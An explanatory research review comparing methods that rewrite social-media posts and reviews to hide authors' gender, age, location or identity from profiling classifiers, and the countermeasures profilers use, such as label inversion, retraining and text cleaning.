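"Rocket start" roughly preserves the meaning of "missile launch", and METEOR counts "criticized" as a match for "criticizes", but no reader would take "tramp" and "kam yung jt" for ordinary writing. Masked BERT's "after campaign launch" reads well but changes the event from a missile launch to a campaign launch. The rest of its headline still made it clear that the tweet had been altered. Dropout BERT's was the only version of the full tweet that fooled anyone, and it fooled one rater. When the original was "ready to go home already", all the raters who saw masked BERT's "ready to go on already" thought it was genuine, and none thought TextFooler's "loan to go houses already" was.

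An author's followers can't compare a post with the original, so they are more likely to notice an awkward word that keeps the meaning than a natural one that changes it. BERT's lower detection rates are useful to an author who doesn't want readers to notice the changes, but they don't show that the posts keep the author's intended meaning.

### Asking people about meaning

Because the automatic scores are crude, researchers also ask people whether two texts mean the same, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Jin and colleagues had people label TextFooler's versions of film reviews as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91. Morris and colleagues asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28, equivalent to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1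 and well below the 4 that Morris and colleagues considered necessary. Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm averaged 2.70.

The two groups used different samples, but the wording of their questions probably explains much of the gap. A review changed to praise a different scene is still "similar" to the original. Asking about the changes draws attention to the words that could be wrong.

*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) proposes a six-level scale that separates more of these cases. One level is for texts with the same topic but a different meaning, which would cover Reddy and Knight's change from burgers to paninis. A higher level is for texts that mean essentially the same but contain unnatural expressions, and the top level also requires well-formed English. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) counts an attack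 as successful only if it fools the classifier and annotators agree that the meaning is the same.

### Sparing the words that a utility task needs

A utility task offers a cheaper test than human ratings. The researcher trains a second classifier for whatever the text should remain good for and checks whether its prediction stays the same. IDT, which stands for Interpretable Dual-Task, builds this into the choice of words. It counts a rewrite x′ of a text x as a success only if both of these conditions hold:

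f_p(x′) ≠ f_p(x)

f_u(x′) = f_u(x)

Here f_p is the classifier for the private trait, such as gender, and f_u is the classifier for the utility task. On TrustPilot, the utility task was to tell whether a review's rating was bad, mixed or good.

The author first trains a substitute classifier for each task. IDT then scores every word using integrated gradients, a method that starts from a blank vector, changes it in small steps into the word's real vector, and adds up how strongly the classifier's output responds along the way. A positive score means that the word supports the prediction. IDT lists the words that support the private trait and drops from the list any that also support the utility prediction. In theory, it can change the remaining words without affecting the rating.

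The method looks up the nearest neighbours of each of these words in a standard set of word vectors. It tries random neighbours for one word at a time, then for two at once, and so on, with a fixed number of attempts at each stage. It rejects any replacement that changes the part of speech of any word in the text. It then picks the remaining version that the private-trait substitute misclassifies with the most confidence. If that version also leaves the utility substitute's prediction unchanged, the researchers test it once on the target classifiers.

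The last row of the first table comes from a review in which a customer wrote that the flowers her sister received were "in lovely condition" and recommended the company. IDT changed "sister" to "wife" and "lovely" to "lush" but kept "beautifully" and "recommend", presumably because they support the good rating. The two changes moved the gender classifier's output from 0.97 for "female" to 0.99 for "male".

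Faustini and colleagues used 3,509 reviews for which the target classifiers had correctly predicted both the author's gender and the rating. The target and the substitute had the same design, and each was trained on a different set of 100,000 TrustPilot reviews, which favoured the attack. "Hidden" in the table means the gender prediction became wrong while the rating prediction stayed the same. The last column is calculated from the others.

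| Method | Hidden | Ratings kept | Words changed | Reviews rewritten | Hidden, as a share of all 3,509 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDT | 45.4% | 99.9% | 5.5% | 922 | 12% |
| TextFooler | 32.3% | 99.1% | 8.4% | 3,116 | 29% |
| BAE | 32.2% | 99.2% | 7.7% | 1,959 | 18% |
| TextBugger | 31.1% | 99.3% | 14.7% | 2,958 | 26% |
| Back-translation | 11.7% | 98.7% | 70.3% | 3,490 | 12% |

ChatGPT, which the researchers asked to disguise the author's gender and keep the sentiment, hid it in 16.8% of reviews. (They used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.)

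The percentages in the first column cover only the reviews that each method rewrote. IDT has clearly the best percentage, but it rewrote only 922 of the 3,509 reviews. It hid the author's gender in 419 reviews, whereas TextFooler hid it in 1,005. Faustini and colleagues report the numbers of rewrites in an appendix and explain that IDT has fewer options because it protects some words and has a strict rule about parts of speech. The two percentages, 45.4% for IDT and 32.3% for TextFooler, also come from different sets of reviews, and the 922 may have been easier than average.

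Which figure matters depends on what the author does when the program fails to return a rewritten review. An author who can leave the review unposted, or rewrite it by hand, benefits from IDT's better odds on the reviews it does return. Someone who wants to run a program on everything they have written would get more protection from TextFooler, but with more words changed. Against a target classifier of a different design, IDT's figure fell from 45.4% to 26.2%, slightly behind BAE.

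Ratings were also easy to preserve, so the 99.9% in the "Ratings kept" column is less impressive than it looks. TextFooler, which doesn't take the rating into account, kept 99.1%. When Faustini and colleagues switched off IDT's protection of utility words, it still kept 99.6%. A typical review was about 270 characters long and usually gave the customer's opinion several times, so replacing a few words was unlikely to hide whether the customer was satisfied. Even the program that wrote about joining deliveries and not using weapons kept 95.3% of the rating predictions while changing three-quarters of the words.

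Protection mattered more on a harder utility task, which used sentences from Shakespeare's plays in the original and in modern English. The aim was to disguise which style a sentence was in without changing a classifier's guess at which of 17 plays it came from. IDT preserved 85.3% of these guesses with protection and 75.7% without it. The share of rewrites that both disguised the style and preserved the guess was 68.1% with protection and 54.8% without it.

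### A good score for a false sentence

The altered review about the flowers has a BERTScore of 0.989, higher than IDT's average of 0.980 for gender. Only two words have changed, the grammar is fine and the rating is intact. But the review is now false, because it says the customer's wife received the flowers, when it was her sister. The disguise depends on the classifier treating a writer with a wife as a man, which it apparently does.

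TextBugger's version of the same sentence uses an accurate replacement, "sibling", though it is less specific than "sister". METEOR would score "sibling" no higher than "wife", because WordNet lists neither as a synonym of "sister". IDT's word vectors are no better at showing which replacement is accurate, because "sister" and "wife" appear in similar sentences.

Other replacements have the same fault. A customer's plan to order more items "for my cats" becomes a plan to order them "for my dudes" (BERTScore 0.988). A British customer's "delivery charge" becomes a "tender charge" (BERTScore 0.994), which was enough to change the predicted country to France. "Parcel Hero", a company name, becomes "parcel entertainer". Faustini and colleagues suggest a rule against changing names, which would fix only the last of these examples.

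Their human evaluation could not have caught such errors. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk read four versions of 50 TrustPilot reviews and said whether each was positive or negative. They agreed with the true label for all the originals, 96.9% of TextFooler's versions, 96.1% of IDT's and 92.1% of those from a back-translation system trained to fool the classifier. This test used only reviews that all three methods had disguised successfully. Workers also rated grammar and fluency from 1 to 5, and those ratings included failed rewrites.

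| Texts | Original | IDT | TextFooler | Trained back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustPilot reviews | 4.16 | 3.80 | 3.84 | 4.26 |
| Essays by learners of English | 3.91 | 3.36 | 3.59 | 3.98 |

IDT scored slightly below TextFooler for fluency in these ratings, despite its rule about parts of speech. One review's average score fell by a full point because IDT had replaced some of its commas with full stops. Nobody asked the workers whether the new reviews said the same thing as the old ones. A worker who read that "my wife" had received lovely flowers would correctly have marked the review as good and the grammar as correct, even if the original had mentioned someone else.

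A gay woman might object to being taken for a man because she has a wife, but Faustini and colleagues think that someone who wants to hide their gender could well accept such a rewrite. That may be true of a flower review, where the detail matters little. In a post about a medical problem, a crime or a dispute with an employer, a false family member could do real damage, and neither the similarity score nor the utility task would detect it.

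### Deleting everything the task doesn't need

IDT looks for the words that reveal the trait and spares the useful ones. *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues, August 2026) presents AgnoSpeech, a program that ranks words by their usefulness instead and needs no model of the private information. It is meant for sharing posts to train hate-speech classifiers without exposing the people who wrote them. AgnoSpeech removes names and other direct identifiers, then ranks the remaining words by how much they help a classifier recognise hate speech and deletes the bottom 40%. An optional last step puts some of the deleted words back at random to make the text more readable.

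The researchers tested it on 1,154 comments by 25 Reddit users and 6,792 tweets by 10 Twitter users. To measure privacy, they trained a hate-speech classifier on the altered posts and then checked how well its internal vectors revealed who wrote each post. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text. Lower values usually mean more natural writing.

| Posts | Hate speech classified correctly | Author identified | Perplexity |
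|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, original | 89.0% | 39.8% | 377 |
| Reddit, 40% deleted | 87.3% | 16.9% | 4,215 |
| Reddit, some words restored | 89.3% | 22.7% | 1,213 |
| Twitter, original | 91.0% | 88.2% | 250 |
| Twitter, 40% deleted | 83.9% | 72.9% | 3,503 |
| Twitter, some words restored | 85.6% | 75.1% | 708 |

On Reddit, the changes barely affected performance on the utility task, and identification fell by nearly half even after the program had restored some words. The results on Twitter were worse. About 70% of those tweets were not hate speech, so a classifier could score about 70% by always guessing that label. The drop from 91.0% to 85.6% therefore removes about a quarter of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Meisenbacher and colleagues account for guessing in their utility measure, which divides the classifier's advantage after the changes by its advantage before them. A similar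 correction would make IDT's 99.9% easier to interpret.

Perplexity can also be a misleading measure of fluency. A tool from OpenAI that replaces personal details with placeholders lowered the perplexity of tweets from 250 to 86. Repeated placeholders are easy to predict, but they don't make a tweet more fluent.

AgnoSpeech suits a researcher who needs data and doesn't mind broken sentences. It would be a poor choice for someone about to post, since a tweet missing 40% of its words reads oddly. The experiment did not measure grammar or similarity of meaning. It covered only authors' identities, and AgnoSpeech may not hide traits such as demographics and political affiliation, which the researchers left to future work. A gendered insult, for example, could be both a strong sign of hate speech and a clue to the writer's gender, and AgnoSpeech would keep it.

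### Translating or paraphrasing the whole post

An author who cares most about fluency can have a program rewrite whole sentences. In back-translation, the program translates a post into another language and back, which often changes the words and sentence structure. The result usually reads well, but no step is designed to hide the trait that the classifier predicts.

Shetty and colleagues used Google's translator to translate 745 blog sentences into other languages and back, along four routes of two to five languages each. A classifier that distinguished teenagers' sentences from adults' had an F1 score of 0.90 on the originals, and the most effective route lowered it only to 0.81. Faustini and colleagues translated reviews into French and back, which changed most of the words but left "my sister", for example, intact. This hid the author's gender in only 11.7% of the reviews.

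Back-translation did much better at hiding the native language of people learning English, with a success rate of 44.5%, about the same as IDT's. The clues to someone's native language are often mistakes and unusual constructions, which translation programs tend to correct. This would also explain why the workers rated the back-translated essays as more fluent than the originals. Many of the clues to gender are in what people write about, and a faithful translation preserves them.

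An obvious remedy is to train the translator to fool a classifier. Shetty and colleagues did this with A4NT, a network that rewrites text from one group's style into another's. It learns alongside the classifier, and training penalises it if another network can't reconstruct the original from its output. On whole blogs, A4NT reduced the classifier's F1 score from 0.88 to 0.32 for age and from 0.75 to 0.39 for gender, with METEOR scores of 0.69 and 0.79 respectively. Another version, with a weaker constraint on meaning, cut the F1 score for age to 0.08, but its METEOR score was only 0.40.

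People gave A4NT's sentences an average of 4.51 out of 5 for similarity to the originals, compared with 4.16 for back-translation. The A4NT rating is for a setting that hid very little, lowering the classifier's F1 score only from 0.90 to 0.79. At the settings that fooled the classifier more often, the researchers asked people only which version of A4NT came closest to the original, so we don't know how much of the meaning those versions kept.

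Some of A4NT's changes altered the meaning of the text. It made an adult sound younger by changing "my wife" to "my crush", and it turned "i do believe all you need is love" into "i dont think all you need is love". Faustini and colleagues trained a back-translation system against a classifier in a similar way. This raised the success rate for native language from 44.5% to 51.8% but added less than half a percentage point for gender. For location, the system collapsed and returned much the same text for every review.

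Paraphrasing programs work within one language and can depart further from the original. Bao and Carpuat compared them with back-translation as ways to hide who wrote Reddit comments. The attribution system placed the right author in its top eight for 93% of the original profiles and 56% of the back-translated ones. With a paraphraser called DIPPER, the figure fell to between 10% and 16%, depending on how heavily the text was rewritten. It fell to 2% with a version that Bao and Carpuat trained further, using rewards for hiding the author and for keeping the meaning and grammar.

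Human readers and an automatic grammar classifier ranked the two systems differently. The classifier accepted 85.5% of the back-translated comments and only 63.3% of those from the trained paraphraser. But when 36 people judged 99 outputs from each system, they found more grammatical paraphrases among the paraphraser's. Both methods also introduced factual errors. Back-translation turned "a deceptive way of looking at it" into "a seductive way", and the paraphraser changed a comment saying that 25% of a person's claims were half true to say that 25% were false.

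A paraphraser that hides an author's identity may not hide traits such as gender, since it can remove habitual phrases without changing the topics that reveal the trait. Ordinary paraphrasing may not hide identity either, because it may preserve the author's style, as *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) points out. *Privacy-Preserving Text Sanitization for Distributed Agents Collaboration via Disentangled Representations* (2026) tested two programs designed to disguise authors, JAMDEC and StyleRemix, on emails by seven people. A word-count classifier's F1 score was 0.825 on the original emails and 0.816 on JAMDEC's versions. One setting of StyleRemix lowered the score to 0.737, but another, which adapts its changes, raised it to 0.970, possibly by giving each author a more consistent style than before. An author can't detect this by reading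 the new text, however natural it sounds, and would have to run it through a substitute classifier.

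## What a profiler can still learn after accuracy has fallen

An author can run an altered post through a substitute classifier to check that the label has changed, but a changed label may still reveal the trait. When Emmery and colleagues' program used the target classifier itself as the substitute, the target's accuracy fell to 0%. For a trait with two labels, 0% accuracy reveals as much as 100%, because a profiler who knew about it could use label inversion, reading every "male" as "female" and vice versa, and be right about every document.

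### Reading the label backwards

Li and colleagues' program, Adv4SG, lowered a gender classifier's accuracy on tweets from 62.25% to 18.42%. A profiler who reverses the classifier's predictions is right about the other 81.58%, and so does better on the obfuscated tweets than on the originals.

The difference is larger when measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as an author's gender in a group that is half women. If the classifier makes mistakes about women and men equally often, a label with accuracy a supplies this many bits:

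I = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

The result is 0 when a is 50% and 1 when a is 0% or 100%. It is about 0.04 bits per post for the original tweets and about 0.31 for the obfuscated ones, or seven times as much.

Altering a tweet can add information because the obfuscator uses the author's true gender. Out of 10,000 tweets, the classifier initially labels 6,225 correctly and 3,775 incorrectly. Li and colleagues altered only the correctly classified tweets, so the other 3,775 stay wrong. Adv4SG flips the labels of 4,383 altered tweets and fails on 1,842. That leaves 8,158 wrong labels, and reversing every label corrects them all, including the 3,775 that were wrong before any tweets were altered.

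The people who lose most are therefore those whose writing is unusual for their gender. If a classifier always labels a woman's posts as a man's, Adv4SG leaves them unchanged, and a profiler who inverts the classifier's labels gets her gender right.

A program that ignored the true gender would not have this effect. Adv4SG flips about 70% of the right labels. If a program flipped the same share of both right and wrong labels, accuracy would be 45%, and inverting the labels would raise it only to 55%.

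The table applies inversion to several of the lowest accuracies on two-label traits.

| Test | Original text | After the changes | After inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv4SG, tweets, gender | 62.25% | 18.42% | 81.58% |
| Adv4SG, blogs, gender | 69.20% | 9.66% | 90.34% |
| Adv4SG, blogs, age | 72.92% | 13.65% | 86.35% |
| Reddy and Knight, Twitter, τ = 0.5 | 69.67% | 22.18% | 77.82% |
| Reddy and Knight, Yelp, τ = 0.5 | 74.72% | 8.13% | 91.87% |
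| Emmery and colleagues, logistic regression | 88.5% | 12.0% | 88.0% |
| Emmery and colleagues, N-GrAM | 94.0% | 42.0% | 58.0% |

In five of the seven tests, the inverted labels are more accurate than the original ones. The exceptions are Emmery and colleagues' tests with masked BERT, where the author had neither the target classifier nor its training data. For N-GrAM, inversion gives 58%, barely above the 55% from always guessing "male". Reducing a classifier's accuracy to 42% usually counts as a worse result for the obfuscator than reducing it to 12%, but it protects the author much better against a profiler who suspects obfuscation.

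Inversion works only if the profiler knows which authors use an obfuscator and has reason to think the obfuscator fools this particular classifier. Suppose that 28% of authors use Adv4SG and the profiler can't tell who they are. Accuracy over all authors is then 0.72 × 62.25% + 0.28 × 18.42%, or 50%, so neither the labels nor their opposites are better than chance. If only 1% of authors use it, inverting everybody's labels would make most of them wrong. A rarely used obfuscator is therefore fairly safe from inversion as long as nobody can detect its use.

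### Aiming for chance

The obvious remedy is to stop changing words when the classifier is undecided. Reddy and Knight's program came close to leaving it undecided on Twitter at τ = 0.8, where accuracy was 48.42%. A label with that accuracy gives less than a thousandth of a bit of information about the author.

An author who can't see the target classifier can't tell when its accuracy has reached 50%. In Emmery and colleagues' experiment, the same altered documents reduced one target's accuracy to 12% and the other's to 42%. An author can bring the substitute classifier's probability close to 0.5, but the target may still favor one label.

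A profiler may also be able to recover information when its average accuracy is 50%. An author could lower accuracy to that level by running Adv4SG on a random 28% of their tweets. But if the profiler can spot the altered tweets, inverting the predicted labels for only those tweets restores the original accuracy of 62.25%. The profiler could also treat low-confidence predictions as suspect, since Li and colleagues report that the classifier's confidence averaged only slightly above 50% on the blog posts whose age label they flipped.

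Randomizing the target label is a stronger remedy in principle. The author tosses a coin and aims for "male" on heads and "female" on tails, whatever their true gender. If the program always reaches its target, the predicted label depends only on the coin toss, so even a profiler who knows the method can't infer the author's gender from that label.

Real programs don't always succeed, and they succeed more often when they push a text in the direction it already leans. At τ = 0.5, Reddy and Knight's program brought accuracy to 22.18% when it pushed texts toward the opposite gender and 88.73% when it reinforced the writer's own. If a fair coin chose between the two, the average would be 55.5%. At τ = 0.8, it would be 64.4%, not far below the 69.67% for unaltered text. So the coin helps only when the program is strong enough to push a text to either label.

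Randomizing also doesn't suit every author. Half of the women who use it will still come across as women, which doesn't help someone trying to avoid harassment on a hostile forum. She may prefer a program that reliably makes her look like a man, even though a profiler who knows about the program could work out that she is a woman.

### Traits with more than two labels

When a trait has more than two labels, knowing that one is wrong doesn't reveal which is right. Adv4SG reduced accuracy on the four-region location task from 47.76% to 2.19%. A profiler who rules out the predicted region still has three left. If the true region is equally likely to be any of those three, a guess is right 32.6% of the time, less often than the classifier was before the attack.

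Although the classifier's label is less accurate after the words are changed, it carries more information about the author's region. With four equally common regions and evenly spread errors, the information rises from about 0.17 to 0.30 bits, out of the two bits needed to identify a region. The increase doesn't help with a single guess, but it does help when the profiler has several posts by the same author. If the classifier never assigns the true region and picks one of the other three at random for each post, there is about a 95% chance that the true region is the only one it hasn't assigned after ten posts.

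The author could avoid this by drawing one region at random from all four, including the true one, and using it for every post. A fixed rule would be less safe. If the program always made Southerners look like Northeasterners, a profiler who learned the rule could reverse it. As with the coin, the random draw hides the true region completely only if the program nearly always succeeds.

### How weak evidence adds up

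A profiler with many posts can also use labels that are only slightly better than chance, most simply by classifying each post separately and taking the majority label. The table shows how often the majority is right if errors in different posts are independent. The columns are for a weak classifier with 55% accuracy, the classifier on the original gender tweets, and the same classifier with its labels inverted after Adv4SG's changes.

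| Posts | 55% per post | 62.25% per post | 81.58% per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 62% | 82% |
| 5 | 59% | 72% | 95% |
| 25 | 69% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 84% | 99% | over 99.9% |

An obfuscator that lowers accuracy to 55% looks almost perfect on single posts, but a profiler who took a majority vote over 101 posts by one person would get the gender right 84% of the time if the errors were independent. The real figure would be lower, because errors in one person's posts are related. A man who often writes about subjects more common among women will be misclassified repeatedly, so once the profiler has many of his posts, another adds little information.

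Two studies measured how profile length affects the identification of authors, but neither measured its effect on inferring their traits. Bao and Carpuat repeated their search among 68,000 Reddit authors with one to 16 comments per author. The correct author was among the top eight guesses 2% of the time with one unmodified comment and 93% of the time with 16. After one of their trained paraphrasers had rewritten the comments, the figure rose only from 0% to 4%. The test covered 100 authors, so 4% means four people, but eight random guesses would include the correct author only about 0.01% of the time.

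The results were less comforting for verification, the task of deciding whether two sets of comments have the same author. The verifier compared short sequences of characters. The paraphraser reduced its success with two or four comments, but Bao and Carpuat report that this advantage had disappeared by eight. That is hard to reconcile with their main results, in which the verifier's score fell from 71.0 to 46.6 for profiles that seem to contain 16 comments. Every pair in the test also came from the same author, so a verifier that always answered "same" would have scored perfectly.

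Most obfuscators treat each post separately, and habits that survive in every post can still link them. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* presents AAST, which chooses the new versions of several posts together. A language model writes a number of versions of each post from a summary. AAST discards the half whose style is closest to the original, divides the author's posts into two bundles, and scores each remaining version c by its effect on the whole bundle:

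L(c) = α × partner(c) − (1 − α) × crowd(c)

"Partner" is how similar this bundle's style is to that of the same author's other bundle, and "crowd" is how similar it is to the closest bundles by other people. α sets how much each counts. A low score is better, so the program favours versions that make an author's two bundles differ from each other but resemble other people's writing.

The researchers tested AAST on 250 Reddit users and 250 bloggers, with up to 16 posts per bundle. The table compares the better version of AAST in each test with Bao and Carpuat's program and with JAMDEC, all at 16 posts. The Reddit score averages 100 divided by the correct account's rank, so 100 means the system always ranked the correct account first.

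| Program | Reddit: ranking score | Blogs: correct account in top eight |
|---|---|---|
| AAST | 39.8 | 61.4% |
| JAMDEC | 54.7 | 83.6% |
| Bao and Carpuat | 92.7 | 94.0% |

Choosing the versions jointly helped prevent linking. With the same generated texts but no joint selection, linking became easier as the bundles grew, while meaning and grammar scores stayed about the same. But AAST's own score on Reddit was only about 2 with one post per bundle, so 16 posts still revealed a lot. Eight random guesses among 250 bloggers would include the right one 3.2% of the time, compared with 61.4% here. AAST also worked less well on very short tweets, which leave little to rewrite.

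Bao and Carpuat's program did far worse here than in their own test. The smaller number of candidates probably explains some of the gap. The gap may also arise because Bao and Carpuat compared rewritten comments with unmodified ones, whereas this test compared rewritten bundles with each other. A program that rewrites all of an author's posts in a consistent way can hide their link to the author's old account but leave them easy to link to each other.

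An obfuscator for gender could use joint selection, choosing changes so that the scores of the posts in a timeline cancel out. If three posts score +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3 on the substitute classifier, their sum is zero even though each post leans toward one gender. This would need fewer changes than neutralizing every post, but a profiler who saw only one of the three would still have some evidence of the author's gender.

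### Cleaning and detecting altered text

A profiler who expects obfuscation can correct the spelling before classifying a post, which removes one of Adv4SG's two kinds of change. An author who anticipates this can use only words with similar meanings. When Li and colleagues tested these substitutions alone, they flipped the classifier's label on about 56% of the gender tweets, which would put its accuracy at about 27%, far below chance. The author may do worse without anticipating the correction, because it also undoes the misspellings in posts that mix both kinds of change, and the classifier will label some of those posts correctly again.

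Changes that readers can't see are especially easy to remove. In *Hijacking Text Heritage*, Dilworth (2026) proposes replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets and hiding invisible characters inside words. He puts the invisible characters after the first letter because many services already strip them from the ends of words, and he suggests lookalikes for services that clean text more thoroughly. But a profiler can convert lookalikes back with a table of equivalents. A Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word also shows that somebody has tampered with the text.

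*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes a defence that adds a string of characters to the end of a text instead of changing its words. The paper used two language models as profilers and measured how much a profiler can recover by cleaning the text.

| Profiler's input | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended text | 53.71% | 57.14% |
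| Defended text | 1.71% | 0% |
| Defended text with the last characters cut off | 27.43% | 0.76% |
| Defended text cleaned by GPT-4o | 23.62% | 33.90% |

Cleaning restored about half of the accuracy at best. Word changes should be harder to remove than an added string, because a profiler can't recover the original "friend" by deleting "buddy".

Detecting that a text has changed is easier than recovering the original. Emmery and colleagues' raters flagged about 62% of the short pieces altered with masked BERT, and 11% of the originals. That isn't accurate enough to identify individual altered posts on a large platform. If 1% of posts were altered, only about one in 19 flagged posts would actually be altered. But evidence also accumulates here over a timeline. Given 20 pieces from each author, the raters would flag about 12 from an author who uses the program and two from one who doesn't.

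A profiler who suspects an author of altering posts can try inversion, or can ignore the posts that look altered and use older ones or replies that the author didn't run through the program.

### Retraining on obfuscated text

A profiler who can spot altered posts can also apply a classifier trained for them. If the obfuscator is public, the profiler can run it on texts by authors with known traits and train on the results. The new classifier learns whatever connection remains between the altered words and the trait. It doesn't need a separate inversion step, because it is trained on the true label for each altered text.

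Li and colleagues tested this defence by running Adv4SG on half of the training texts that their classifier had labelled correctly, adding the altered versions to the training data, and retraining the classifier. They then ran Adv4SG against the retrained classifier. Its success rate on gender tweets fell only from 74.03% to 71.82%, and for location it stayed at 97.40%. On one blog task it fell from 82.28% to 75.95%, and on the other it rose from 88.61% to 89.87%. Judging by the percentages, the samples may have been only around 80 to 110 texts, in which case most of these differences could be due to chance.

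Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a classifier to recognise 15 bloggers from 80 posts each and tested it on another 20 each. It used 555 features of style, such as the frequencies of letters, function words and parts of speech. The obfuscators were DS-PAN, which simplifies sentences by fixed rules, and Mutant-X, which replaces words using a genetic algorithm. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent after different kinds of training. Random guessing would give 6.7%.

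| Training texts | Tested on originals | Tested on DS-PAN | Tested on Mutant-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 76.7 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| DS-PAN versions | 57.3 | 68.6 | 57.3 |
| Mutant-X versions | 72.0 | 48.5 | 75.7 |
| Both kinds of altered text | 68.3 | 63.9 | 69.0 |
| Both kinds and originals | 66.3 | 61.2 | 68.8 |

When the profiler knew which obfuscator the author had used, retraining recovered 97% of the accuracy lost to Mutant-X and 69% of that lost to DS-PAN. Both programs change words in fairly regular ways. If an author often writes "street" and the obfuscator keeps replacing it with "sidewalk", the retrained classifier can learn to associate "sidewalk" with that author. DS-PAN was harder to counter, but it changed the text more, with an average METEOR score of 0.38 against 0.46 for Mutant-X.

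The profiler doesn't have to identify the obfuscator exactly. Training on the original texts together with both kinds of altered text gave between 61.2% and 68.8% accuracy on all three tests. Accuracy was lower when the profiler trained on text from the wrong obfuscator. Training on DS-PAN versions still improved accuracy on Mutant-X from 44.3% to 57.3%, but training on Mutant-X versions left accuracy on DS-PAN at 48.5%, slightly below where it started. These results only partly support Zhai and colleagues' claim that training on altered text tends to help even when the profiler guesses the wrong obfuscator.

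The two studies probably disagree mainly because Li and colleagues let the obfuscator respond to the retrained classifier, while Zhai and colleagues didn't. In Li and colleagues' test, the obfuscator made a new attempt and could use the retrained classifier to choose its changes. The test therefore shows that retraining doesn't make a classifier hard to fool, but it leaves open whether the retrained classifier could have correctly classified the tweets that Adv4SG had already altered.

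A profiler can retrain its classifier after an author's posts are public. The author can then respond only by editing or deleting those posts, and the profiler may have kept copies. The author also never sees the retrained classifier. Zhai and colleagues' order of events, in which the profiler acts last, is therefore more realistic for most authors.

Other differences may matter too. Their blog posts were much longer than 15-word tweets, so more features of style remained for a classifier to learn from. A classifier that tells 15 people apart can use any personal habit, while one that predicts gender needs patterns that many people share. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their classifier's weak learning ability may have contributed to Adv4SG's success.

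Rewriting whole texts seems to hold up better than replacing words. In *TAROT*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2024) repeated the retraining test on film reviews by ten authors. Retrained classifiers regained accuracy on reviews altered by two programs that edit words and phrases, but mostly not on reviews rewritten by language models. Before retraining, the strongest version of TAROT reduced the classifier's accuracy from 99.78% to 34.74%. However, it changed a reviewer's love for a story "even though it was a tad corny" into praise for its action, personality and humour. A profiler may still be able to infer a trait by reasoning about the content of a rewritten text.

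Retraining is hardest when the profiler has no obfuscation program to copy. An author who picks replacements by hand from a list of candidates, or who switches between obfuscators, makes matching training data harder to produce. Zhai and colleagues likewise expect retraining to work less well against new obfuscators that profilers don't have.

### What formal guarantees add and cost

All these tests depend on the profilers that researchers thought to try. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on what any profiler can learn from an output. It does so by making the replacement of words random. Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2024), in *A Collocation-based Method for Addressing Challenges in Word-level Metric Differential Privacy*, use a version for single words. The program adds random noise to a word's vector and publishes the word nearest to the result. For any two original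 words w and w′ and any published word z, the procedure M must satisfy:

P[M(w) = z] / P[M(w′) = z] ≤ e^(ε d(w, w′))

Here d is the distance between the two words' vectors, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. A smaller ε means more noise and a stricter limit. For two words at a distance of 2, an ε of 0.1 sets the limit at e^0.2, or about 1.22, so whatever word the program publishes is at most 1.22 times as likely to have come from one of the two as from the other. With an ε of 5, the limit is e^10, or about 22,000, which rules out very little.

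If ε were 0.1 and no two words in the vocabulary were more than 2 apart, one published word could move a profiler from even odds on the author's gender to at most 1.22 to 1. This limit applies to the text itself, so the profiler can't get past it by retraining a classifier or inverting its labels.

However, the limits multiply from word to word. For a post of 15 words, the factor could reach e^3, or about 20, and for ten such posts e^30, or about ten trillion. These are worst cases, but the guarantee does weaken as a timeline grows. To keep a fixed limit for the whole timeline, the author would have to divide the budget among all the posts and add more noise to each. The guarantee also covers only the words that the program randomizes. In the word-by-word version of the experiment, the program left common function words unchanged, and Zhai and colleagues' classifier used those words among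 its features.

Researchers in this field routinely test two profilers. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) defines a "static" profiler, trained on original texts, and an "adaptive" one, trained on texts altered by the same procedure as the posts being profiled. The table labels these "fixed" and "retrained", respectively. The first two rows come from the word-level experiment, the next four from *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2025), and the last two from *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box* (Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2024). All figures are F1 scores multiplied by 100. The values of ε can't be compared between methods because they belong to different procedures.

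| Method | Task | Original text | Fixed | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on each word, ε = 0.1 | Ten Yelp authors | 90.6 | 16.4 | 56.4 |
| Noise on each word, ε = 0.1 | Gender, TrustPilot | 68.7 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
| DP-BART, ε = 1,000 | Ten Yelp authors | 96.3 | 17.0 | 61.1 |
| DP-BART, ε = 1,000 | Gender, TrustPilot | 72.5 | 59.5 | 60.4 |
| PrivFill, no noise | Ten Yelp authors | 96.3 | 24.9 | 70.8 |
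| PrivFill, no noise | Gender, TrustPilot | 72.5 | 60.2 | 65.5 |
| Paraphrase, ε = 25 | Gender, blogs | 68.1 | 41.9 | 38.8 |
| Paraphrase, ε = 100 | Gender, blogs | 68.1 | 67.8 | 61.9 |

DP-BART adds noise to a language model's internal representation of a whole text. PrivFill uses a model to replace each sentence in turn with one that fits the surrounding sentences. The version of PrivFill in the table has no formal privacy guarantee.

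When noise was added to each word, retraining the profiler raised its score for identifying the Yelp authors from 16.4 to 56.4. A test without retraining would therefore have greatly overstated how well the noise protected them. This agrees with Zhai and colleagues' results.

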